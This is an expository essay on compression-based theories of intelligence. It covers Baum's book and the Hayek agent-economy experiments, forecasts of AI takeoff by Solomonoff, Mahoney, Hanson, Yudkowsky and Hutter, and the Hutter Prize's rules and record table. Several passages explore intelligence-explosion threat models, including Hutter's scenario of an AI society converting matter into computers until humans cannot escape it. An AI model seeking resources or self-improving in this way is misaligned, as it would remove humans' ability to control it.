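In a review also titled *What Is Thought?*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Aarre Laakso objects that WinZip compresses files, but nobody thinks it understands them. Baum could answer that WinZip doesn't compress a wide enough range of data into a small enough space. Laakso asks why a "SuperWinZip" that compressed more things better would understand them either, and finds no answer in Baum's book.

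The book partly answers Laakso's objection. According to Barbu (2004), in *Cognitive Science*, Baum distinguishes between recognizing structure and exploiting it, and argues that a theory that covers only classifying data is incomplete. Baum's compact program has to behave effectively in the world, which WinZip does not do. But this also means Baum's theory is not purely about compression, because the program needs goals and actions as well, much as AIXI needs rewards and planning on top of Solomonoff's predictor.

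The program also has to run fast enough to be useful. The blog post *Eric Baum* (2009) notes that the basic equations of particle physics fit on a single sheet of paper but are little help in designing a jet. The world may therefore be highly compressible even if a brain could not run any short program for it in time to act. Useful programs work at intermediate levels, describing solids or people instead of quarks. The post expresses uncertainty about how Baum's version of minimum description length accounted for running time.

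Barbu raised a different problem. Baum holds that most of our concepts are innate, so how do they all fit in 10 megabytes? If the genome used all 80 million bits for, say, 50,000 concepts, each would get 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of plain text. Reusing code would save space, as would storing a tendency to learn a concept instead of the concept itself. But the more a person learns after birth, the less of the mind's program is in the DNA, and Baum's argument requires much of it to be there.

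### The cost of finding the program

A short program can be very hard to find. One could try every program in order of length, but each extra bit doubles the number of programs to try. With 10<sup>35</sup> trials, evolution could have tried every program up to about 115 bits long, but Baum estimates that the program it found is 80 million bits long.

So evolution must have searched more efficiently. Baum imagined an algorithm that finds the best program of *n* bits after testing only *n*<sup>4</sup> candidates. For 80 million bits, that is about 4 × 10<sup>31</sup> candidates, few enough for evolution to have tested. The algorithm is hypothetical, but hill climbing, which makes a small change and keeps it if it helps, might do something similar. It tests each change within a program that already works, which makes it possible to identify the changes that help.

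Baum also thought that evolution had become better at searching. It took billions of years to arrive at genes that work as meaningful units, such as one that in effect codes for "build an eye here". After that, mutations could rearrange whole parts. A single mutation can give a fly a second pair of wings in place of its balancing organs. Such a fly may not do well, but the change is at least functional, whereas most random changes to an ordinary computer program break it.

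In the 2008 paper, Baum was pessimistic about AI. He called simulating evolution directly "hopeless", because no computer would ever match the number of creatures that evolved, and those creatures also had a real world to interact with. He thought writing the program by hand was hopeless too, because the mind seems to contain many ingenious modules and working out each one would take at least a doctoral dissertation. Finding compact programs is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm for it is fast in every case.

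That last point is weaker than it sounds. A problem that is hard in the worst case can still have many manageable cases. Also, the hard problem is finding the most compact program, which nobody needs. Barbu reports that Baum said a program only has to be sufficiently smaller than the data.

To get around this, Baum proposed a design tool in which people would name concepts and supply examples, and an automatic search would then find code for one concept at a time. We can't see inside our own mental modules, but we know when we use them and can give examples of what they do, so he argued that the tool would give "a huge jump on evolution".

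### The Hayek experiments

Baum intended to automate the search with a program called Hayek, which he had been developing since the 1990s. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, tested it on stacking colored blocks. One stack serves as a template, and three other stacks hold the same blocks in a random arrangement. Hayek has to copy the template onto one of the three, moving one block at a time from the top of a stack, and then declare that it has finished. It gets a reward only if the copy is correct. Any programmer can write a program for this, but Hayek started from random code and had to discover what the task was.

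Hayek is a population of small programs, called agents, that have money and trade with one another. At each step, the agents bid for control of the blocks. Each agent computes the moves it would make and bids its estimate of what the result is worth, up to its total wealth. The highest bidder pays the previous owner, makes its moves, and then collects the next winning bid. Suppose an agent pays 5 for control, moves some blocks, and sells control for 8. It makes a profit of 3 because it left the blocks in a state that another agent bid more for. If the buyer then finishes the stack and earns a reward of 10, it makes a profit of 2. Agents that grow rich produce mutated copies of themselves, and agents that lose their starting capital are removed. Each agent also pays a small tax on every instruction it runs, which puts slow code at a disadvantage.

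This works because of two rules, that someone always owns the blocks and that no agent can create money by trading. An agent can therefore profit in the long run only by helping the whole group earn rewards. When Baum and Durdanovic broke the rules, the system performed much worse. One variant picked the winner of each auction at random, with better odds for higher bids, and never solved problems of more than six blocks.

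With the rules in place, the best run solved almost 90% of problems with 200-block templates, after about a week of training on an ordinary computer of the time. With three colors, there are about 10<sup>95</sup> such templates. Competing methods could solve problems with at most eight blocks. The agents had divided into "cleaners" that removed wrong blocks, about a thousand "stackers" that each tried a different way of adding correct ones, and "closers" that declared the job finished.

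Hoare (2004), in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does*, objected that Baum had given the experiment a jump-start. The agents had a built-in function that counted how many blocks were already correct, which gave them most of what they needed to make a sensible bid. The complaint is fair for the 200-block result, but Baum and Durdanovic also ran Hayek without the function, and it evolved an approximation of it and solved problems of about 50 blocks. After a further change to the programming language, Hayek consistently found the exact function, but the runs were perhaps 100 times slower and had reached only 20 blocks after a week. An earlier version, in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), had needed rewards for partial progress.

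It's less clear that Hayek found anything compact. A thousand agents is a lot of code for a task that a person can program easily, and this version could only handle stacks up to some finite height. A sister version in a more powerful language did learn a program that worked for any number of blocks. Hayek did worse on Rubik's cube. In each of several set-ups, it learned to solve about half of a scrambled cube and then stopped improving. As the cube gets closer to being solved, making progress without undoing earlier work takes longer sequences of moves, and these get exponentially harder to find as their length grows. Schaul (2005), in *Evolving a compact, concept-based Sokoban solver*, tried to evolve compact code for a warehouse puzzle in a Hayek economy, with Baum as one of the supervisors, and reported insights into "how hard this problem is".

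### What large networks have shown about compactness

Baum expected little from neural networks, although he had done respected early work on them. According to Barbu, Baum wrote in the book that they are "not sufficiently powerful to describe minds". According to the 2008 paper, a system that can add knowledge too easily, without enough constraint, will just memorize its examples.

This has turned out to be largely wrong. Networks with billions of parameters do memorize some of their training data, but they also write, translate and program in situations that were not in that data. They start from random parameters, with no innate concepts. Baum had argued that people learn a language mostly by attaching labels to modules they already have. In 2020 Palermo still thought that a machine could reach human-level language only by interacting with a world and learning language in relation to it.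 *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts the view that the mind is made of inherited modules with the view that the brain is mainly a general learner. Language models don't settle which is true of people, but they show that a general learner can acquire language if it has enough text. They need far more words than a child ever hears, which fits Baum's view that children learn so fast because of innate biases.

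The networks are also large. Llama 2, the Meta model that Delétang and colleagues used to compress Wikipedia, takes up about 14 gigabytes, or 1,400 times Baum's figure for the genome. This is consistent with the Occam bound, which guarantees that short programs will generalize but doesn't imply that long ones will fail. But it shows that a program's length in bits can be a poor guide to how well it will generalize.

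One explanation is that a large network can contain a simple rule. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues for this, but acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory, non-circular justification for the razor. If this explanation is right, Baum was correct that simplicity matters but wrong that a designer has to enforce it by keeping the program short.

One could also compare DNA to the short program that sets up and trains the network, and an adult brain to the trained network. That comparison would count against Baum, because the training program contains almost no knowledge of the world, and the network gets that knowledge from the text.

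People wrote that text using minds that evolution had already built. In 2009 the blog post *Eric Baum* suggested that the best hope for AI was to exploit what evolution had already found, and that the future might be "machine learning guided by human Mechanical Turk workers" (people paid to do small tasks online). This was a good guess, since developers train models on human writing and then often on human judgments of their answers. Baum's 2008 plan to borrow concepts from people had the same aim, though he expected programmers to supply the concepts one by one.

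### Slow search, fast copying

Baum described building general AI as "significantly more challenging" than most authors believed, because evolution had done so much of the computing. But in the closing passage that Hoare quotes, he wrote that better methods for evolving programs that "recurse their growing intelligence to improve the evolution", together with jump-starts and faster computers, "could well produce thinking machines". He gave no date or rate of progress in either statement, and the conclusions about speed come from his readers.

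Bayesian Investor Blog's *Book Review* (2004) concluded that AI progress would be "less sudden" than the reviewer had previously thought. Baum had convinced him or her that truly general-purpose learning machines won't work, and that much of intelligence consists of good biases, which take large amounts of real-world data to choose. If so, no single clever algorithm could take a machine from weak to superhuman in a few weeks. The success of language models undermines the claim about general-purpose learners. The claim about data has held up better, although the data was already available in bulk.

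The 2009 blog post drew a pessimistic conclusion from the computing power needed to evolve a brain. Most forecasts at the time were based on the power needed to simulate one, which is vastly less. Evolving one may take too much even after many more years of faster chips. But this argument is about when human-level AI arrives, and has little bearing on how long takeoff lasts once it does. It also holds only if developers have to repeat evolution's search, and training on human text lets them skip much of it.

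The small size of the final program, by contrast, suggests that AI could advance quickly once the search succeeds. The search may take billions of years, but nobody has to repeat it, and a 10-megabyte file takes a second or so to send. An AI developer that found the right program could run it on all its computers the same day, though a 14-gigabyte network is also easy to copy. Compactness matters more for rediscovery and reuse. If the missing insight is only a few thousand bits long, competitors can learn it from a short description and add it to systems they already have. But a genome needs years of growth and experience to produce a mind, and a short program for AI might likewise need a long and expensive training run before it could do anything.

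Baum's account of human origins offers some support for a fast takeoff. He thought that the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence lies largely in programs that people pass on through speech, which build on modules that evolution had already supplied. If so, a fairly small change started a process of improvement much faster than genetic evolution. AI systems can share what they learn more completely than people can by talking. But people took many thousands of years to get from speech to science, so the example doesn't show that a takeoff must be fast.

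A fast takeoff would be more likely if, as Baum hoped, programs became better at improving programs. Baum and Durdanovic tried this on a small scale by letting some Hayek agents specialize in creating other agents and paying them a share of the profits their creations made. After a week, the system did 30% to 50% better than a control run in which random mutants replaced the agents these creators made, so the creators had learned something useful. But running the creators took so much computing time that the system did no better than Hayek without them.

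## Early forecasts of takeoff from compression theorists, 1985 to 2012

Baum did not forecast how fast AI would progress, but three others who linked intelligence to prediction and short programs did, and their conclusions differed widely. Solomonoff calculated in 1985 that machine researchers could speed up their own improvement so much that his equations reached infinity within years. Matt Mahoney, who runs a text compression benchmark, argued in 2008 that a program gains very little by rewriting itself, and he expected AI to be slow and enormously expensive. Hutter concluded in 2012 that computing speed might explode without an explosion in intelligence.

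Solomonoff and Mahoney disagreed mainly about what limits AI research. Computing power is the only input in Solomonoff's model, while Mahoney thought the scarce input was information from the outside world.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985) laid out a series of milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. The first was a general theory of problem solving, which he thought could take 1 to 50 years to find. Five or ten years later, he expected machines that could usefully work on improving themselves and machines that could read almost any English text. A machine about as good as a person at solving problems in fields such as mathematics and computer science would follow a few years after that. After roughly ten more years, there could be ten thousand copies of it, enough to match all the world's creative computer scientists.

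Solomonoff estimated that the research community's work was halving the cost of computing every four years. He reasoned that if machines doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve in two years. The same money would then buy more machine researchers, who would make computing cheaper still.

His model of this loop has two equations. The size of the research community, people and machines together, is *c*, which starts at 1 when there are only people. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, which also starts at 1, and *R* is the yearly spending on machine researchers. Then

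dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c.

In the first equation, the community grows at a rate equal to spending times what the money buys. In the second, the percentage growth rate of *x* is proportional to the size of the community. If *c* stayed at 1, *x* would double every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173.

Combining the equations takes one step. The second is the same as dx/dt = A c x, and dividing the first by it gives dc/dx = R/(A c). Integrating from the starting point gives R x = R + A(c<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2, and so

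dc/dt = R + A(c<sup>2</sup> − 1)/2.

In ordinary exponential growth, the rate is proportional to *c*, so every doubling takes equally long. Here the rate is proportional to c<sup>2</sup> once *c* is large, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, just as 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never adds up to more than 4. Solomonoff called the end of this process the "infinity point".

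When R is 1, a year's spending at the starting prices is enough to buy machines equal to the whole human community, and Solomonoff's infinity point comes after 4.62 years. It comes after 11.11 years if R is 0.1 and 21.51 years if R is 0.01. Exact integration gives about a tenth of a year less in each case. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

With R at 0.1, the community grows as follows.

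| Years from the start | Size of the research community |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5.3 | 2 |
| 9.8 | 10 |
| 10.9 | 100 |
| 11.0 | Infinite |

Solomonoff used this value of R for his main forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. Forty years of halving would bring that down to about $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the infinity point around 2036, provided the theory of problem solving was ready in time. He expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, not to become literally infinite. He compared the effect to a century of inventions and discoveries, including relativity, cars, lasers and digital computers, arriving in a single year.

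About 20 years pass between the first human-level machine and the infinity point, so this is a slow takeoff as the term is used here. But most of the growth comes at the very end. Halfway through the last 11 years, the community has only just doubled, so an observer could easily conclude that nothing dramatic is happening.

### What the infinity point depends on

These equations describe the economics of research, and nothing in them comes from Solomonoff's theory of prediction. They give an infinite result only under strong assumptions.

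The most important assumption is that research never gets harder, so that each halving of the cost of computing takes the same amount of work as the last. If each halving instead takes twice as much work as the last, the second equation becomes dx/dt = A c, and the infinity point disappears. With R at 0.1, the community and its computing power would both eventually double about every 5.3 years. Solomonoff recognized that costs had kept falling only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, there was only "a faith based on performance of the past".

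In the model, new machines also start work as soon as someone pays for them. Near the end, the community grows from 100 to 1,000 in about 38 days, which leaves no time to design a chip or build a factory. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls the time it takes to go around a feedback loop once the "generation time". He shows that growth can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time rapidly approaches zero. If every new generation of chips took at least six months, there would be no infinity point, but growth could still be faster than exponential. Ord thinks people have neglected this middle case.

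Solomonoff had doubts about treating ten thousand machines as equal to ten thousand people. In an afterthought, he wrote that he might have underestimated the cost of brain-like hardware by a factor of 3 to 10. But he might also have overestimated the amount of hardware needed by at least the same factor, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than people can by talking.

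Finally, the model has no term for data or experiments, so its researchers need only computing power to make discoveries, however little new information they receive.

### Mahoney's limit on closed programs

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list whether anyone had a working model of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He ruled out simulated evolution because the agents had to work out for themselves which of them were better, and in simulated evolution the experimenter's scoring rule decides that. He knew of no such model, even in a simple simulated world, and asked why anyone should believe that people were about to achieve RSI in the real world.

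Mahoney listed arguments on both sides. He noted in favor that evolution had needed only about ten million bits of genetic information to produce brains that can learn about a billion bits of knowledge, so the design of a mind might be simple enough for people to understand. He argued against it that an agent able to reliably produce or test a more intelligent agent would already be that intelligent, and that no program can output a program of greater Kolmogorov complexity than its own.

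Three months later, Mahoney drafted a paper that tried to make this precise. In a message quoted in Denis's reply, *Re: A model of RSI* (2008), he explained that he counted only improvement that used no outside information. This excluded machine learning, schooling and evolution, though books about how to write books might qualify.

According to Yampolskiy, in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, Mahoney considered a series of programs in which each writes the next and does better than the one before at a fixed goal. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the *n*th program grows no faster than the logarithm of *n*.

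The same reasoning applies to the steps of a single program that runs on a deterministic computer and receives no input. The original program and the instruction "run this program for *n* steps" are enough to recreate its state after *n* steps. Apart from a short fixed phrase, the instruction adds only the number *n*, which takes about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) bits to write. The state's complexity therefore can't exceed the original program's by more than about that many bits. A million steps add at most about 20 bits, and a trillion add at most about 40, the length of five characters of plain text.

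By Mahoney's figures for people, a closed program would need at least 2<sup>990,000,000</sup> steps to get from ten million bits to a billion. A child gets the missing bits by looking, listening and reading. If intelligence requires a lot of knowledge, this argument implies that an AI sealed off from the world could never acquire enough, and that progress could be no faster than the supply of data allowed.

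Mahoney had two more reasons to expect slow progress. In tests of about 200 compression programs, he found that prediction accuracy, which he treated as intelligence, rose with the logarithm of computing time and memory. Each equal gain in accuracy therefore required multiplying time and memory by the same factor. The programs he tested used at most about a million operations per byte, and he estimated that human-level prediction would take 10<sup>14</sup> operations per character. He also doubted that a small "seed" program that improved itself would provide a shortcut. Mahoney wrote that finding the simplest such program was "equivalent to compressing code", a hard search problem much like the one Baum described.

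About ten years after his 2008 paper, Mahoney estimated that automating all human labor would cost roughly $1 quadrillion. He imagined many specialized systems, built by different people and competing with one another. The total covers several billion human-level intelligences at a few hundred thousand dollars each, which is close to what Solomonoff had expected the hardware for one human-level machine to cost by 2005. Their forecasts therefore differ much less on the price of a machine than on whether the first machines would quickly lower the price of later ones.

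### What computation alone can add

Mahoney's bound is correct, but Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of ability because it ignores running time. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from only the rules, by playing against itself, and became better than any human. If it had played 100 million games, one could describe the trained version as the original program plus an instruction to play that many games, and the number takes only about 27 bits. By this measure, the trained and untrained programs are almost the same, even though the untrained one needs thousands of hours of computing before it can play well.

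The same reply applies to Mahoney's claim that an agent able to produce a smarter one would already be that smart. A reader commenting on *contra anton on kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* restates this as the claim that a machine can build only machines it could already simulate. The reader accepts this for unlimited computing time, but points out that the new machine may run much faster than the simulation. An agent that needs ten years to design a better agent is less capable than that agent in the meantime.

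Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, addressed a similar argument in *Complexity and Intelligence*. He imagined a universe that a 500-bit program could specify completely. Describing everything that ever happened in it would take almost no information beyond those 500 bits. If intelligent life evolved there, this limit on the universe's complexity would have held throughout without preventing it.

These examples show that computation can add something useful without saying how much. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to measure it. They use minimum description length, but allow only programs that finish within a time limit. From these they choose the program P with the smallest total of

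length of P + average number of bits P needs to encode the data.

The first part, "epiplexity", measures how much structure an observer with that much computing time can learn from the data. The second part, time-bounded entropy, is whatever still looks random to that observer.

A long string of alternating 0s and 1s has low entropy and low epiplexity, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Coin tosses have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, since the best program treats every outcome as equally likely. A good pseudorandom generator stretches a short secret key into a long string that scores the same as coin tosses. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is barely more than the length of the key, but no fast program can distinguish it from real randomness. So, as far as any realistic observer can tell, a computation can turn a 256-bit key into a billion bits of new information that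 contain nothing worth learning.

Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity with prequential coding, by taking the length of the whole code and subtracting the bits the final network would need to encode the same data. They also use a stricter method, which usually gives estimates several times lower, but the two methods largely agree on which data contain more structure.

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on cellular automata. In these automata, each cell in a row is either on or off, and a fixed rule sets its next state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. There are 256 possible rules. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

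| Rule | What happened in training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict perfectly | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Maximal | None |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

The rules are equally short and take the same amount of computing to run, yet only rule 54 produced much that was worth learning. Computation can therefore create useful structure from almost nothing, but not reliably, and the length of the program doesn't predict whether it will.

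Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues counts against treating loss as a measure of intelligence. They trained models on records of chess games in two formats. One put the moves first and then the final position, which a simple calculation can work out from the moves. The other put the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. With enough computing power, the second format produced a higher loss but also more epiplexity, so the format with the lower loss taught the model less. The researchers suggest that the second format forced the model to understand the board better.

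Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task. The theory also lags well behind the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that some data have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but they acknowledge that this is very little compared with what models seem to learn from natural data.

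Mahoney's point about outside data still holds in a narrower form. AlphaZero had the exact rules of chess and could always tell who had won. A program can likewise check whether a proof is valid or whether one piece of code runs faster than another. It can't determine by computation alone whether a new drug is safe, unless it can simulate the human body accurately. Self-improvement could therefore be fast where a computer can check the results and slow where someone has to run an experiment. AI research includes both kinds of work, so one would need to measure the feedback, as researchers have begun to do since 2024.

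### Compact insight or accumulated content

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects writing by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, much of it from 2008, on a related disagreement. In terms of compression, they disagreed about whether a strong mind differs from a weak one by a short program or by a large store of knowledge.

Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter most. If so, a single project that found them could pull far ahead of others, because it would need little that they had. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that is good at improving other things should either stall when applied to itself or "FOOM", his word for explosive growth. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely.

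Hanson thought that minds become powerful mainly by accumulating content. He admired Cyc, a long-running project whose staff entered common-sense facts into a computer by hand. Many people and companies produce and trade content, so it would be hard for a single project to outgrow the rest of the world alone. Hanson compared such an attempt to UberTool, an imaginary company that keeps its best tools to itself and uses them only to make better tools.

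Hanson still expected growth to accelerate. He estimated that the world economy had doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. If intelligent machines caused a similar jump, the economy could double every month or even every week. Someone can therefore believe that content matters most and still expect a very fast takeoff, as long as the whole economy takes part.

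Language models give each of them some support. The short program that trains a language model is general enough that Cyc's hand-entered facts seem unnecessary, but it is useless without text that millions of people wrote.

### Hutter on speed and intelligence

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Hutter considered Solomonoff's feedback argument the most compelling reason to expect a technological singularity, meaning a point at which some measure of progress becomes infinite. He quoted Yudkowsky's version, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of research and the researchers are programs running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months, so the total never exceeds four years. Hutter also assumed that computing power was doubling every 1.5 years instead of every four. In Solomonoff's model, with R at 0.1,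 this change halves the time to the infinity point to about 5.6 years.

Hutter then distinguished a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. The argument directly supports only a speed explosion.

To separate the two, he imagined a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If extra computing power speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the programs notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. They make discoveries at what feels to them like a normal pace. If their speed approaches infinity at some date, they live through an endless future in what is a finite time for everyone else.

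Human observers outside the simulation would see the simulated society speed up. For a while, they could record events and play them back slowly, falling further behind, but eventually they would lose track. Hutter supports this with an argument from compression. The inhabitants have reason to compress their data, since this saves memory and reveals regularities. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression, so a highly intelligent society might look like noise to outsiders.

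So perhaps neither group would experience an intelligence explosion, and Hutter asks in what sense one would then have happened. But people can judge intelligence by its results without following the thinking behind them. Someone who can't understand a chess program's reasoning can still see that it wins. Hutter's own alternative scenario is a stronger example. If the simulated society expanded by turning more and more matter into computers, people outside would have to compete with it for resources, and eventually they could not even escape.

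Hutter's analysis of a single agent bears more directly on forecasts. Speeding up an agent gives it more time to think between observations, which should improve its decisions. But the agent also receives less information per hour of its own time. To a researcher running 1,000 times faster than a human, an experiment that takes a day seems to last almost three years. Hutter suspected that even a very fast thinker can do only so much with limited information. This is close to Mahoney's concern about data, but it treats data as a bottleneck rather than a strict limit.

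Hutter was also skeptical of some other routes to an intelligence explosion. He thought one was implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even if algorithms improved, but he gave little argument for this. He also saw no clear evidence that larger groups make better decisions, though adding inhabitants might help a society invent faster, and an ant colony does seem more intelligent than an ant.

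### Whether intelligence has an upper bound

By Legg and Hutter's definition, every agent has an intelligence score between 0 and 1, and AIXI has the highest possible. This limit seems to rule out an intelligence explosion.

Hutter used games to examine this. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, the best strategy would be easy to learn, and nobody could play better than that, however fast their computers became. Chess also has a best strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but that takes far too much computing, so players can keep getting closer to perfect chess without reaching it.

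Whether that looks like an explosion depends on the scale. Suppose a chess program's score *I* rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. One could just as well report 1/(1 − *I*), which ranks all players in the same order but grows without limit as *I* approaches 1.

| Score *I* | 1/(1 − *I*) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Each of the last two steps is tiny on the first scale but a tenfold increase on the second. Hutter found the first scale more natural, because a program that scores 0.001 higher plays only slightly better. But he pointed out that a slight advantage can decide who survives. In a society of agents close to the maximum, a small difference in score might determine which of them controls the resources.

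If people are already close to the maximum, even machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. Hutter doubted that people are that close but could not rule it out. He observed that people are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, without being faster, and he saw no good reason to think that the progression ends with us. The score can't settle the question because, as Leike and Hutter showed three years later, it depends heavily on the choice of machine used to define it.

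Forecasts based on compression face the same difficulty, because loss can't fall below the entropy of the text. A chart of loss must therefore flatten eventually, however capable the models become. If the lowest achievable loss for some text is 0.50 bits per character, a fall from 0.60 to 0.51 would look modest on the chart but would eliminate nine-tenths of the avoidable error.

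## The Hutter Prize: design, results and critics, 2006 to 2026

Hutter's arguments about an intelligence explosion were thought experiments, but his compression contest produces data. Since 2006 the Hutter Prize has paid people to compress an extract of Wikipedia into fewer bytes than the previous winner. The extract has changed only once, so one can compare results years apart, which is rare among tests of AI. The record has fallen by roughly 1% a year. Language models improved far more over the same period, and the prize's rules account for much of the difference.

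### The rules and the reasons for them

A Hutter Prize entrant submits a program that compresses enwik9, the first billion bytes of English Wikipedia as it stood on 3 March 2006. The output must be a program that recreates the file exactly, without a network connection or any other input. The score is the combined size of the two programs. Under the current rules, neither program may use a graphics processor (GPU), more than 10 GB of memory or more than 100 GB of disk space. The time limit is 70,000/T hours, where T is the computer's score on a standard speed test. One of Hutter's test machines, a laptop, scores about 1,427, which allows 49 hours.

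Hutter explains the Hutter Prize's design in its FAQ. He chose Wikipedia because it covers a broad range of human knowledge and contains few spelling mistakes. He requires an exact copy partly because he sees no fair way to judge an approximate one. Counting the size of the output program stops entrants from hiding the text inside it. Counting the compressor too means that hand-built word tables add two to three times as much to the total size, since both programs need a copy. Hutter prefers short programs that work out such tables from the text.

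The size rule also serves the same purpose as held-out data. A network trained on the whole internet may have seen the test text, and no one can be sure that a secret test set has stayed secret. But memorizing the text doesn't improve the score if the network's parameters count towards it.

The limits on time and memory are meant to reward ideas over spending. One of the most successful early contestants had no computer with enough memory and had to cycle 7 or 8 km to use one with 512 MB. Hutter considered penalizing running time instead of limiting it, using Levin's rule of one extra bit for each doubling. But a program that took 30 days would then be penalized only 21 bits more than one that took a second, which is less than three bytes in a file of 110 million bytes. He excludes GPUs because they favor methods that split into many identical calculations, which he thinks discourages other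 kinds of ideas.

Since 2020, winners have had to publish documented source code under an open-source license. The Russian-Ukrainian programmer Alexander Rhatushnyak, who won the first four awards before this rule, never released the source code of his winning programs. Hutter worried that the ideas in them might be lost.

Payment is in proportion to the improvement. If the old record is L bytes and the new one is S, the award is

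€500,000 × (L − S)/L,

and Hutter pays nothing for an improvement of less than 1%. The fund doesn't shrink after an award, so someone who halved the record three times would earn €750,000. Hutter calculates that a series of 1% improvements would pay out €500,000 in total by the time the file reached 43 MB.

### From 100 megabytes to a gigabyte

The contest began with a €50,000 prize fund and a smaller file, enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the same text. Hutter started small because many home computers of the time could not handle a gigabyte, and because a clever compressor might be very slow even on a short text.

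Bowery (2020) announced the move to enwik9 and the €500,000 fund in *Hutter Prize Goes Big* on 21 February 2020. Hutter also raised the limits on time, memory and disk space tenfold. By then researchers were making rapid progress by training models on billions of words, and Hutter thought that an adult holds about a gigabyte of non-visual information. If so, human-level compression might be possible only on the larger file.

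Nobody beat the new starting record for almost a year, so from January 2021 Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day. Artemiy Margaritov then beat the record by 1.13%, enough to win without the relaxation. According to Slashdot's *New Hutter Prize Winner*, the long wait still raised the award by 60%, to €9,000.

| Date | Winner | Program | Size in bytes | Improvement | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
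| **enwik8** | | | | | |
| March 2006 | Starting record (Mahoney) | paq8f | 18,324,887 | | |
| September 2006 | Rhatushnyak | paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 6.8% | €3,416 |
| May 2007 | Rhatushnyak | paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 3.5% | €1,732 |
| May 2009 | Rhatushnyak | decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 3.2% | €1,614 |
| November 2017 | Rhatushnyak | phda9 | 15,284,944 | 4.2% | €2,085 |
| **enwik9** | | | | | |
| July 2019 | Starting record (Rhatushnyak) | phda9 1.8 | 116,673,681 | | |
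| May 2021 | Margaritov | starlit | 115,352,938 | 1.1% | €9,000 |
| July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar | fast-cmix | 114,156,155 | 1.0% | €5,187 |
| February 2024 | Kaido Orav | fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 1.4% | €6,911 |
| September 2024 | Orav and Byron Knoll | fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 1.6% | €7,950 |

On enwik8 the record fell by 16.6% in 11.6 years, or 1.5% a year. Much of the drop came in the first six months, and the rate from September 2006 to November 2017 was 1.0% a year. On enwik9 the record fell by 5.0% between July 2019 and September 2024, also 1.0% a year.

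The last record is dated 3 September 2024, when Bowery (2024) opened a 30-day public comment period in *Begin 30 Day Comment Period On Kaido Orav's fx2-cmix*. Hutter made the award on 8 October 2024. At the end of June 2026, the Hutter Prize's main page listed no later award, and the next winner needed a total below 109,685,197 bytes. Counting the time without a winner lowers the rate of improvement on enwik9 to about 0.7% a year.

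Ibrahim Marcouch wrote cmix-lex, which builds on fx2-cmix, and *cmix-obias* builds on cmix-lex. Its developers made the code 76% faster and used the time saved for a larger neural network. They also added a small pretrained correction network whose parameters take up 23,002 bytes. They call *cmix-obias* a Hutter Prize submission and report that it restores enwik9 exactly, but they give no total size. As of June 2026, neither program appeared among the winners.

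Some of the steps in the table are gains in speed more than in compression. In June 2021 Knoll entered a program called cmix-hp, with an archive of 113,712,798 bytes. Hutter told Knoll by email that month that it was too slow "by any measure". Kumar's winning archive in 2023 was 33,420 bytes larger than Knoll's, but Kumar had made much the same method run fast enough to qualify. By 2024 Hutter had also raised the time limit from 50,000/T hours to 70,000/T.

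### How a winning program works

*fx2-cmix* (Orav and Knoll, 2024) describes the current record holder. The program uses arithmetic coding, which wastes almost no space, so making the compressed file smaller depends almost entirely on better prediction. It predicts each bit by combining the output of 461 models, a technique called context mixing.

Each model predicts the next bit from a different part of the preceding text, called its context. One might use the last three letters and another the last two words. A "match model" finds an earlier passage that matches the most recent text and predicts that the same continuation will follow. There is also a small neural network. Most of these models predict poorly on their own, but they are right in different places.

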